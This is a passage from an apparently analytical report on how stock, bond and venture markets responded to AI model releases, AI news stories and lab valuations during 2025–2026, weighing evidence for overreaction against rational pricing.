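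Alibaba and Tencent also make open-weight models, yet their shares barely moved. Taboga argues that their cloud services, customers and distribution protect them when models become cheap. The small share of AI models in each company's value could explain this just as well, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the table. If AI models made up 4% of Alibaba's value and that part fell by 35%, the shares would fall by 1.4% even if nothing protected the AI business.

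Taboga does not claim that either release caused the falls. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also revaluing chipmakers as a group, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. He warns that the releases may have lowered prices by more than the observed falls, because some of the other news may have pushed prices up.

The 4.4% fall in Alphabet's shares on 16 July 2026, after the report of a delay in its AI work, also belongs on his list. It accounts for about two-thirds of the 6.5% fall in the table, so attributing the whole fall to the Chinese rival Kimi K3 would wrongly include the reaction to Google's own problems.

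Adjusting for the market also changes the comparison. If Nvidia's shares normally move twice as much as the S&P 500, the market's 1.5% fall on each occasion explains three percentage points of Nvidia's fall. That leaves an abnormal return of −14% in January 2025 and only −1.6% in July 2026, when Nvidia did better than other chipmakers. General market movements could explain the Kimi reaction among American companies, but the DeepSeek reaction is far too large for that.

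OpenAI and Anthropic were both private in July 2026, so Taboga used futures that let traders bet on a company's share price before it lists. These futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges. The OpenAI contract fell 5.0% and the Anthropic contract 1.8%, much less than Zhipu and MiniMax fell. Few people trade these contracts, so the figures are weak evidence.

The same story therefore produced different reactions. Investors seem to have considered which companies each model would hurt, and on the whole they reached different and sensible conclusions. That counts against the idea that they sold AI shares simply because a headline said China had caught up, but it does not show whether they sold too much.

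### Whether the DeepSeek fall was an overreaction

The timing is the best reason to suspect an overreaction. DeepSeek published the $5.6 million figure on 27 December 2024, and anyone could download R1 from 20 January, but Nvidia's shares did not fall until 27 January, the day most people on social media began discussing R1. The news that weekend was more about DeepSeek's popularity than its technology, as its app had just become the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Similarly, EntreMed's shares soared on results that a journal had published five months earlier.

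The later recovery is weaker evidence of an overreaction than it looks. *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) cites the DeepSeek rout as an example of an AI-related fall that later reversed. To recover from a 17% fall, a share must rise by about 20%. If a share's daily moves are random with a standard deviation of 3%, its moves over a year have a standard deviation of about 47% (3% × √250). Nvidia's shares could easily have risen by 20% within a year even if the price on 27 January had been right.

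Demand for chips is a more direct test, since investors had feared that it would fall. Nvidia's revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same period a year later. Taboga also estimated AI usage with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. Weekly usage rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64% to 23%, but usage of those models still grew almost fortyfold. Cheaper AI led people to use so much more of it that spending on chips rose, a pattern economists call the Jevons paradox.

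The fear turned out to be wrong, but it may still have been reasonable. If investors came to see a one-in-three chance that cheap training would permanently halve Nvidia's profits, the fair price would fall by a third of 50%, or about 17%. Two times out of three, profits would not halve, and the fall would look like a mistake afterwards. A single case can't show whether investors had the odds wrong.

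Investors also had good reason to be unsure whether the Jevons paradox would hold. For spending to hold steady after a 90% price cut, usage has to rise tenfold, and nobody knew in January 2025 whether it would. Later data did not make the answer obvious. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used detailed OpenRouter records from January 2024 to April 2026. In their simplest comparison, an open-weight model priced 1% lower had only about 0.45% more usage, which would mean less spending. After they allowed for lasting differences between models, the figure rose to about 1.2%, which would mean slightly more spending. With stricter controls, the link between price and usage disappeared. Much of the growth in usage had other causes, above all AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and use far more tokens than a conversation.

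The week's delay also has an innocent explanation. DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure was self-reported and left out earlier research and failed experiments, so investors had reason to wait for outsiders to try the model before selling. The figure, published in December, mattered much more once many programmers had confirmed that R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science.

On balance, it made sense for Nvidia's shares to fall. The wave of attention probably explains part of the size and timing of the drop, because so little about the technology changed between Friday's close and Monday's. But no one has shown how far the shares should have fallen, so calling the drop an overreaction is a judgement about what is likely.

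### The companies that gained

Investors who merely panicked about AI would have sold the shares of AI's users as well as its suppliers. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, tested whether they did. He excluded AI providers and their hardware suppliers from his sample of US companies. He counted a company as exposed to generative AI if managers or analysts mentioned it at least once in the company's earnings calls in 2023 and 2024, and 733 companies, about a fifth of the sample, met this test. He then measured abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January 2025, controlling for industry, size, profitability and other traits.

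The exposed companies did about 1.2 percentage points better than the others. Together they were worth $16.7 trillion, so Zhao estimates the gain at about $200 billion, a third of the roughly $600 billion that Nvidia lost in a day. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. Companies that had talked about older kinds of AI but not generative AI gained nothing.

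Zhao attributes the gains to companies being able to run a free model on their own computers, which saves them fees and keeps their data private. If so, the gains should be larger where money is short or secrets matter. Companies with tighter finances did gain more, as did those with high research spending and those in competitive industries.

He also checked whether the gain later reversed, which would have suggested overreaction. It did not, and the exposed companies kept outperforming over the next two weeks and the next month. Their managers became more likely to talk about adopting open models, and analysts raised profit forecasts for the companies. Press coverage of them also became more positive after their shares had risen, as would be expected if share prices affect coverage.

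Zhao acknowledges that his share-price tests cannot rule out hype. Managers who mention generative AI on calls may run the kind of company that excites investors whenever AI is in the news, and a month is a short time for that excitement to fade. His method also relies on a single week, the one in which President Trump took office. To check whether this mattered, he repeated the analysis with companies that had talked about tariffs and found no effect. But anything else that helped technology users that week would still inflate the result.

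Within days, investors had bid down shares in companies that sold expensive AI and bid up shares in companies that bought it, a pattern that is hard to explain by indiscriminate fear. A newspaper reader who understood the simple story that AI had just become cheaper would have made the same trades, so coverage may well have helped prices move in the right direction.

### Thirty releases and the bond market

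A single episode can always have other explanations, so several researchers have studied many releases together. If unrelated news is equally likely to raise or lower prices on any release date, its effects should roughly cancel out over dozens of releases.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around the release dates of AI models. The July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The paper uses bonds because a share price depends on both a company's future profits and the value people place on future money, and a government bond largely isolates the second. A bond's yield, the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until it matures, falls when the bond's price rises.

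Economic theory suggests that yields should rise if investors start to expect dramatic progress in AI. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today, and so do people who fear that AI will kill everyone. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates.

Andrews and Farboodi found the opposite. Long-term yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this could be chance, they repeated the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases, and corrected for having tested many kinds of bond. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability of a movement as large as the real one by chance was about 4%. For 30 days on either side it was 13%, which is not strong evidence. A different test, which shifted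 the bond data in time instead of moving the release dates, gave 8% and 15%.

The study also tested whether the content of the news mattered, using forecasts from Metaculus, a website that asks its users when a general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved closer to the present around 17 releases and further away around 13. Bond yields fell clearly only around the 17. This supports the view that investors respond to what a model reveals and not merely to the publicity around its launch, but the support is limited because forecasters and bond traders read the same articles and could be misled together.

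In a 2025 version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi covered only releases from 2023 and 2024 and also found that yields fell. The pattern held when they added another year, in which the labs released more than half of the models in the sample.

Investors' reasoning is less clear. In the simplest economic model, the fall in yields implies that the average AI release reduced expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year, which would make the releases bad news for the economy. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post that the newsletter thetwocents published with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, gives a more positive explanation. Faster growth raises tax revenue far more than government spending, which makes US debt safer, and investors accept a lower yield on safer debt. Kung, Paron and the newsletter estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points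 of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. On this explanation, falling yields could mean that investors had become more optimistic about AI.

The size of the early estimates is a reason to doubt them. Björkegren (2026) pointed out in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that they imply AI releases in 2023 and 2024 alone pushed long-term yields 1.5 percentage points below where they would otherwise have been. The average yield was only about 4.25%, so this would make AI releases one of the biggest influences on the world's largest bond market.

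Björkegren repeated the study with 47 releases, of which 23 were open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Fifteen trading days after a closed model came out, the yield on 30-year bonds was 13 to 18 basis points lower than 15 trading days before the release. Around open-weight releases, the yield rose by 11 to 15 basis points. With both kinds combined, the effect was close to zero.

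It is unclear why open and closed models should have opposite effects, because the technology is much the same. Open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest, or investors may expect the gains to go to different people. The dates may also have happened to coincide with other news. Results for open models were less robust than those for closed ones, and in some of Björkegren's checks they were hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

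Björkegren divided the releases by their score on Arena, by their distance from the best model at the time, by whether forecasters expected general AI sooner, and, for open models, by whether the lab was Chinese. None of these consistently explained the movement in yields. This bears on whether investors react to labels, because if they were responding to measured capability, the better models should have moved yields more. But with only 47 releases split in half, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

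His result on forecasts also conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's. Both studies used the same forecasting question but included different models and periods, and the findings are less certain if they depend on those choices.

### Whether the lab's name matters

If a lab's name affected share prices, a release by a famous lab should move them more than an equally good release by an obscure one. Borri and colleagues came closest to testing this. They estimated how strongly each US company's share price moved with weekly growth in AI usage on OpenRouter. The most exposed large company was AppLovin, which sells advertising software, and the least exposed was the vaccine maker Moderna. The researchers then measured how much better shares in the most exposed fifth of companies performed than shares in the least exposed fifth around model releases.

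They compared 29 releases by five labs that they called frontier providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) with 36 by other companies, including Alibaba, Mistral, Moonshot and xAI. The table gives the advantage of the most exposed companies from the day of release to five trading days later.

| | 29 releases by the five labs | 36 releases by other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adjustment | 1.73% | 0.98% |
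| After adjusting for the market | 1.23% | 0.71% |
| After also adjusting for company traits and recent price trends | 0.93% | 0.25% |

The famous labs' releases seem to have had almost twice the effect of the other labs' releases before adjustment and nearly four times the effect after it, but the ratios make the gap look much more certain than it is. Dividing each average by its reported t-statistic gives its standard error, which before adjustment is about 0.52 points for the famous labs and 0.38 for the others. If the two groups are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.52² + 0.38²), or about 0.65 points. The difference is 0.75 points, and chance alone would produce one that large about a quarter of the time. The adjusted figures give much the same result.

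Even if the gap were certain, it would not prove that lab names matter, because the groups of releases also differ in quality. The 36 other releases include a small Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, business models from IBM and an image generator. Investors learn more about the future of AI from a new OpenAI flagship than from any of these, regardless of how reporters describe OpenAI.

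A cleaner test would pair each release by a less famous lab with one of similar measured capability by a famous lab. Some of xAI's releases might qualify, since the classification puts xAI among the "others" although its models have at times ranked near the top on Arena. But there would be few pairs, and given how much the results varied between releases, a dozen would be enough to detect only a gap of more than about two percentage points, which is larger than the whole effect in the table.

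Two other results from Borri and colleagues make it less likely that publicity explains their findings. Over the whole period, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by about 60 basis points a week. In weeks without a release by one of the five labs, the gap was 34 basis points, so over half of it remained when there was no launch to write about. The gap also did not shrink when they recalculated each company's exposure after allowing for the number of Google searches about AI, a measure of public attention.

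The most exposed shares began to outperform several days before the famous labs' releases. In Andrews and Farboodi's data, bond yields also started moving before the releases. Articles published on the day of a release can't have caused these earlier changes. Rumours might have, as might the outside experts whom labs often let try a model before the public.

### Falls on little news

The releases in these studies gave investors new information to evaluate, even if it was only a set of test scores. In February 2026, several groups of shares fell sharply after announcements that contained much less new information.

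Wittenstein and Vlastelica described a sequence of share price falls after AI announcements. Anthropic released tools for lawyers and financial researchers, and shares in companies serving those professions fell. Shares in insurance brokers fell after the launch of a program connected to OpenAI. Altruist, a little-known start-up, then announced a product, and shares in wealth managers such as Charles Schwab and Raymond James fell. Finally, a former karaoke company with less than $2 million in quarterly revenue issued a press release, and investors sold shares in logistics companies. Range's *The AI Scare Trade Moves From Software to the Entire Economy*, a company blog post, identifies the former karaoke company as Algorhythm Holdings and reports that shares in the truck broker RXO fell by 20%.

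Anthropic's tools were real products from a lab with strong models, so a fall in its new competitors' shares could have been reasonable. The reaction to the press release is harder to defend, because a tiny company's description of its own software is poor evidence that the software works, let alone that it will cut an established broker's value by a fifth. An investor could argue that if even this company could build a freight tool, anybody could, but investors could have known that the week before.

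The theory of noise-trader risk helps to explain how such a fall could happen. A buyer that day had to worry that the next announcement would push the price down again before it recovered. In De Long and colleagues' theory, pricing errors should last only if they affect many companies at once. The fear that AI would replace intermediaries did, spreading within days from software to insurance, wealth management, property and freight. Miller's argument does not apply, because it concerns doubters who cannot sell a share short, and anyone who thought RXO too cheap needed only to buy it.

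Other investors were selling for the opposite reason, doubting that AI would earn back the more than $600 billion that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet planned to invest in 2026. The four companies together lost nearly $1.5 trillion in market value after they began to report earnings on 28 January. Microsoft and Amazon each fell by more than 16%. Alphabet, which most investors regarded as the group's biggest winner from AI, was 11% below its recent peak.

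The two fears could both come true, although Julia Wang of Nomura, a Japanese bank, said they could not. AI could destroy the profits of law-software companies and brokers while competition between labs keeps the price of AI too low to repay the investment, in which case customers would get most of the benefit. Having both fears therefore does not prove that investors were irrational, although it seems unlikely that many of those who sold RXO had reasoned this way.

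Wittenstein and Vlastelica quoted investors who saw the selling as an overreaction, but they wrote in mid-February, only days after most of the falls and too early for a reversal to show.

### The Citrini scenario

The clearest example of a story that contained no news came a week later, when Citrini Research, an investment newsletter, published a long post written as if from 2028, looking back on an economic crisis caused by AI. In it, AI replaces office workers, unemployment passes 10% and share prices fall by 38%. Companies produce more than ever, but people without jobs can't buy the output, and even well-paid borrowers start to default on their mortgages. The writers called it a scenario, not a forecast.

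On the following Monday, 23 February 2026, the Dow fell by 800 points and IBM's shares fell by 13%. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman noted that the post contained opinion and no new facts, and thought it may have contributed to the fall. He compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which frightened listeners already anxious about the economy and the threat of war.

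Krugman's comparison also suggests the main alternative explanation, that other news caused the fall. In the days before it, the US Supreme Court had struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had imposed new ones, and the European Union had suspended work on its trade deal with the United States. Investors also feared an American attack on Iran. Any of these could have lowered the Dow that Monday even without Citrini's influence. García's finding that gloomy columns move prices more in recessions suggests that the two explanations could work together, with bad news making investors nervous and a vivid story then influencing what they sell.

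The case for distortion is stronger if the scenario was also wrong, and several economists thought it was. Krugman argued that productivity gains would lower prices, leaving most people with more to spend and so making up for the lost spending of those who were worse off. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, reported a similar objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, that AI companies could not earn billions unless somebody could afford to buy what AI produced. These objections concern the predicted depression, but they do not show that IBM or any other company was safe from competition, and Krugman accepted that AI might disrupt many businesses.

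In a related question, the Kent Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked its panel of finance professors whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would "substantially reduce current stock market valuations" of companies with many white-collar employees (*AI and Stock Prices*). The centre's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports the result, with each answer weighted by the expert's confidence.

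| Answer | Share of the panel |
|---|---|
| Agree | 10% |
| Uncertain | 61% |
| Disagree | 21% |
| Strongly disagree | 8% |

Doubters outnumbered those who accepted the claim by almost three to one. John Campbell of Harvard said that companies could cut staff and keep their profits if AI did not destroy what made customers choose them. Anil Kashyap of Chicago thought Citrini assumed that large organisations would change much faster than they plausibly could. Haoxiang Zhu of MIT, who accepted the claim, expected even surviving companies to lose the power to set their prices.

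This does not show that investors had overreacted, because the question was about prices after the February falls. Robert Stambaugh of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that in an efficient market nobody should expect a large drop from current prices for any reason, because those prices already reflect forecasts. A professor could therefore disagree with the statement and still think investors had been right to sell in February. The most common answer was that nobody could tell, which is hard to reconcile with falls of 13% or 20% in a few days. But large uncertainty can also justify large moves, if a small change in a company's odds of ruin greatly affects its value.

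The losses were also narrower than the headlines implied. Lichtenberg reported that on 24 February the S&P 500 was less than 2% lower than a month earlier, while software shares had fallen about a third from their peak of the previous year. Investors had mostly moved money from one kind of company to another. This is what one would expect if AI stories affect which shares people hold more than how much they invest in shares overall.

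### November 2026

By 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading, the main US share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows. The decline could have had several causes, which are hard to separate because an event study needs a dated announcement to measure from, and the level of an index doesn't provide one.

Higher interest rates would have lowered share prices without any change in opinion about AI. For example, if investors required a return of 5.5% instead of 5%, a $100 share that pays a fixed sum forever would fall to about $91. Investors may also have lost confidence in spending on AI, as some did in February. OpenAI's difficulty raising as much money as it wanted would fit that explanation. Gloomy coverage could have added to either effect.

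Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, which does not fit easily with a general loss of faith in AI as the cause of the fall in the indexes. The rise fits better with a shortage of cash. SpaceX and Anthropic together sold more than $150 billion of new shares between June and November. If buyers sold other technology shares to pay for these, then part of the fall came from investors raising money to buy into a lab that the press had called a leader for much of the year.

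## Where investment and researchers went

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI funded their growth mainly with venture capital. Deal records show where the money went, but not why investors chose these companies.

### A few companies took most of the money

AI companies received half of the world's venture funding for the first time in the last quarter of 2024. Their share stayed near 50% for a year and then jumped to 80% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Crunchbase figures republished by CryptoRank (2026). In that quarter OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion and the self-driving car company Waymo $16 billion, which together made up nearly 65% of all venture funding worldwide. Two quarters earlier, the three largest rounds came to about $20 billion out of $97 billion, according to The Star's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025).

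The US figures come from PitchBook, which tracks private investment. In the first quarter of 2026, investors put $195.6 billion into five companies (PitchBook, 2026) and $71.6 billion into all other US start-ups, based on the $267.2 billion total in GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026). OpenAI's round alone was 46% of the quarter's total, so the timing of a single deal can substantially change quarterly shares. Half-year figures are steadier. AI companies received 86% of the $412.7 billion that US investors spent in the first half of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), up from 65% for most of 2025, according to PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*.

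GamesBeat quoted a comment on the first-quarter report that capital was consolidating around "a narrower set of perceived winners than ever before". Journalists could be steering a lot of money if they shape which companies are seen as winners, though much of the concentration would probably have happened without them. Since 2022, the pension funds and other institutions that supply venture firms have paid in $169 billion more than they got back, and PitchBook thinks this has made them favour established firms. Five venture firms raised 73.1% of the new money committed in the first quarter of 2026, and a firm with billions to spend needs very large deals.

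OpenAI's biggest backers also have direct knowledge of the company. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, noted that Microsoft has joined at least four of its funding rounds, including the one in March, which Nvidia and Amazon also joined. These companies sell chips or computing to AI labs, so they can watch a lab's orders instead of relying on what they read about its prospects. Some of their investment also comes back to them as sales, which gives them a reason to invest that doesn't depend on which lab is ahead.

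### Valuations and the Anthropic listing

OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $852 billion in March 2026 and $1.25 trillion in November. Anthropic's rose much faster, from $183 billion in September 2025 to a listing valuation of $1.5 trillion (Combs, 2026, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*). Over the same period, journalists began to call Anthropic a leader.

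Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 1,127%, or about twelvefold, in the year to the third quarter, according to Deutscher, while its valuation rose about eightfold. Investors were therefore paying roughly a third less for each dollar of revenue than a year earlier. This is evidence against the valuation being driven mainly by excitement, although investors normally pay less per dollar of revenue as a company grows and its growth becomes harder to sustain. Stan reported that Anthropic also lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge.

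The listing gives some evidence of excitement. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97, or about $1.75 trillion, a fall of some $260 billion within hours without any obvious news to explain it. A few weeks earlier, one shareholder had reportedly suggested aiming for about $1 trillion. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, so a small group of buyers set the price for the whole company, which largely fits Miller's argument about optimists.

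The first-day gain of 17% was unremarkable, however. The average since 1980 is a little under 20%, according to the finance professor Jay Ritter, who keeps the standard record of US listings. Research on publicity and listings is mixed. *In Search of Attention* (2011), by Da, Engelberg and Gao, measured interest in newly listed companies by Google searches for their names. Companies with more searches gained more on the first day but did worse over the following year, which suggests overreaction. *The Long-Run Role of the Media* (2014), by Liu, Sherman and Zhang, counted press articles before the listing and found that companies with more coverage had higher valuations, more analysts and more institutional shareholders years later. Reporters may have picked the better companies, or the publicity itself may have brought in shareholders who stayed.

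### Whether venture investors follow the press

The evidence on press coverage of private companies is thin. Petkova, Rindova and Gupta found in *No News Is Bad News* (2013) that new technology companies with more coverage in specialist trade publications raised more venture capital, while coverage in the general press made no detectable difference. Venture investors may learn from reporters who know an industry well and ignore the rest, or promising companies may attract both trade reporters and investors.

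An experiment avoids that problem. For *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (2017), Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws sent about 17,000 emails on behalf of 21 start-ups to investors on AngelList, a fundraising website. They randomly varied whether each email described the founders, the company's sales and user numbers, or its existing investors. Investors responded strongly to information about the founders but not, on average, to the other two. That counts against the idea that investors simply copy one another, but someone deciding whether to put $1 billion into OpenAI is in a very different position from investors making small, early investments.

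Investors can have good reason to copy one another, which makes copying hard to prevent. Suppose that each fund studies a lab and reaches the right conclusion 60% of the time. The first two funds invest. The third fund's own study is unfavourable, but it infers from the others' decisions that their studies were favourable, so it invests too. Every later fund faces the same choice, and twenty investors may end up relying on two studies. If the lab is a bad investment, there is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both of those studies were wrong. Even an accurate press report that two famous funds had invested would spread such a mistake faster.

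Gompers and Lerner, in *Money Chasing Deals?* (2000), found that when the money flowing into venture funds doubled, the prices they paid for start-ups rose by 7% to 21%, but the start-ups did no better afterwards. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson, in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2020), found that venture firms that were lucky early on did better for years afterwards, apparently because success gave them access to better deals, not because they chose better. Being labelled a leader could help an AI lab in the same way, by bringing in money that pays for better models.

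Private labs also tell investors little. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked about OpenAI's revenue projections, its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares, according to Axios. Because investors have so few published accounts to check against, one wrong number in the press could do more damage to a private lab than to a listed company.

### The $70 billion figure

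On 29 September 2026, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, incorrectly reported for Axios that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the figure at $50 billion and explained the gap.

The two numbers came from different accounting methods. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales of this kind. The $70 billion figure added the partners' cut back in because some investors had wanted to compare the two labs directly. Profit is the same under both methods. But readers saw the larger number without the explanation, even though Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026)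 had described the difference at the start of September.

The mismatch also exaggerated OpenAI's growth. In August, Bloomberg had reported annualised revenue of over $40 billion, apparently calculated by OpenAI's usual method. Comparing this with $70 billion gives a rise of up to 75% in about a month, but the like-for-like rise was at most 25%.

| 2026 | Annualised revenue reported for OpenAI | Valuation reported |
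|---|---|---|
| March | | $852 billion, raising $122 billion |
| August | Over $40 billion | |
| Mid-September | | $1.2 trillion under discussion |
| 29–30 September | Nearly $70 billion | About $1.4 trillion sought, raising at least $30 billion |
| 8 October | About $50 billion | |
| 6 November | | $1.25 trillion, with $11 billion of up to $20 billion received |

The valuation OpenAI was discussing with investors rose from $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion in the two weeks when the $70 billion figure appeared. *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (Hilotin, 2026) reported the lower target on 16 September, and The Straits Times reported the higher one two weeks later, in *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* (Dina, 2026) reported the new valuation and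 the $70 billion together. Press coverage is very unlikely to have caused the rise. The $1.4 trillion and $70 billion figures became public within a day of each other and both described what OpenAI was offering investors, so the articles probably resulted from the fundraising pitch.

Investors do not seem to have relied on the report that OpenAI's revenue was $70 billion. A valuation of $1.4 trillion would have been 20 times that figure, and the same multiple of the corrected revenue, $50 billion, would have been $1 trillion. After the correction, they invested at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which was 25 times the corrected revenue and more than the valuation under discussion before the $70 billion report appeared. They seem to have had the correct figure, since OpenAI had shown it to prospective investors in a presentation, according to a source cited in *AI stocks crumble on report that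 OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026).

The correction to the $70 billion figure appears to have surprised stock-market traders. On 8 October shares in OpenAI's partner Oracle fell 5.5%, those of the cloud company CoreWeave fell 8% and Nvidia's fell 2.9%. Share indexes had opened lower that day, before the report came out, and Intel fell almost as much as Oracle, so the correction explains only part of these falls. A researcher could estimate that part by checking whether the same shares had risen when the $70 billion figure first appeared. A rise in September followed by an equal fall in October would be an unusually clear measure of the reporting error's effect on share prices.

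Wheatley reported that annualised revenue grew 77% during the third quarter, but a month later Deutscher described the same 77% as growth over a year.

OpenAI raised less money than it wanted. 金融界's *OpenAI完成约110亿美元新一轮融资首轮交割 估值达1.25万亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news site, attributes the shortfall to the sell-off in listed AI shares and growing worry about the industry's spending. The revenue correction may have added to that worry, but nobody has isolated its effect.

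Lenders' decisions do not match the revenue figure. In June, SoftBank tried to borrow $6 billion against its OpenAI shares, but the loan stalled because lenders doubted the valuation (The American Bazaar, *SoftBank faces setback in bid for OpenAI-backed financing*, 2026). In July it asked for $10 billion and offered a corporate guarantee (Stanciuc, *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders*, 2026). By mid-September, two weeks before the $70 billion story, it had an $11.9 billion loan from about 20 banks to help fund OpenAI (Business Standard, *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push*, 2026). A guarantee lets a bank rely on SoftBank instead of on OpenAI's shares, which probably mattered more than press coverage.

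Lenders turned cautious again in the autumn, though their caution towards weaker borrowers began before the correction. CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer bond investors big concessions, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. In November banks tightened terms for AI borrowers more widely. The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report, links this to falling share prices and local votes against data centres.

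### When a rival's share price changes a company's plans

If listed AI shares fell too far in the autumn, OpenAI's smaller round would be an example of a pricing mistake in one market reducing investment in another. In *Noisy Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (2019), Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues tested whether this happens. They studied price falls caused by mutual funds selling shares after clients had withdrawn a lot of money. These funds have to sell regardless of what they think of the companies, so their heavy selling pushes prices down for a while without reflecting new information about those companies.

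Competitors of the companies whose shares had fallen cut their own investment, although nothing had changed in their business. Managers seem to read rivals' share prices as a sign of demand and cannot tell a forced sale from bad news. The cut was smaller where managers had better information of their own.

Labs that depend on outside money should be even more exposed. Baker, Stein and Wurgler found in *When Does the Market Matter?* (2003) that investment was almost three times as sensitive to share prices at the companies most dependent on selling shares as at the least dependent. By that logic, a bad story about AI would hurt OpenAI more than Google, which can pay for its models with advertising revenue.

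### What a wrong label costs

Suppose that two equally good labs share 100 units of money, and each produces the square root of what it receives. The best split is 50 each, for a total of 2 × √50, or 14.14. Now suppose that investors wrongly believe lab A to be 1.5 times as productive as lab B. They move money until the last unit seems to earn the same in both places. An extra unit at a lab with x units produces 1/(2√x), so they choose x to satisfy

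1.5/√x = 1/√(100 − x)

Squaring both sides gives x = 2.25 × (100 − x), so A gets about 69 units and B about 31. Total output is 8.32 + 5.55 = 13.87, which is 2% below the best possible. The loss is small because the money moved from B is still productive at A, though slightly less so.

The result changes if a lab needs at least 40 units to train a competitive model and produces nothing with less.

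| How productive investors think A is, compared with B | A's share | B's share | Loss of output with no minimum | Loss if each lab needs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 times | 59 | 41 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1.25 times | 61 | 39 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 1.5 times | 69 | 31 | 2% | 41% |
| 3 times | 90 | 10 | 11% | 33% |

Raising the exaggeration from 1.2 to 1.25 increases the loss from 0.4% to 45%, because B's funding falls below the minimum and is all wasted. Further exaggeration reduces the loss, since less money goes to B, which cannot use it.

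A media label can also be useful when training a competitive model requires a minimum investment. If investors had only 70 units, splitting them evenly between two labs would leave each with 35, too little to train a competitive model. Any story that persuaded investors to back only one lab would help, even if a reporter had picked that lab at random.

How well the example fits real labs depends on whether a minimum level of funding exists and on who provides the money. DeepSeek's R1 suggested that the minimum might be lower than most investors believed. Google and Meta fund their own models, and Google did not run short of money during its three years as a supposed laggard. The labs at risk of falling below the minimum because of a bad label are independent ones, such as Mistral. The example also assumes a fixed total of 100, but an exciting story about a leader may attract money that would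 otherwise have gone into property or government bonds.

### The case for hot markets

Some economists think new technology needs overinvestment. William Janeway, an economist who spent decades as a venture investor, argued in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012) that nobody can calculate the return on a truly new technology in advance, so careful investors will not fund enough failed attempts, but investors in a bubble will. Many investors in nineteenth-century railways and 1990s fibre-optic cables lost their money, but the tracks and cables remained for others to use.

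In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (2013), Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared start-ups that first raised money when venture funding was plentiful with those that did so in quieter times. The start-ups from hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt. But those that went public had higher valuations when they listed, and more patents, which later inventors cited more often. If investors in hot markets were merely careless, failures would have risen without better successes. The pattern held even for the most experienced venture firms.

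This defence fits the AI boom only in part. In their account, plentiful money helps innovation because investors can try many odd ideas cheaply. But in early 2026, nearly three-quarters of US venture money went to five companies. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of US venture funding in the first half of the year, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026).

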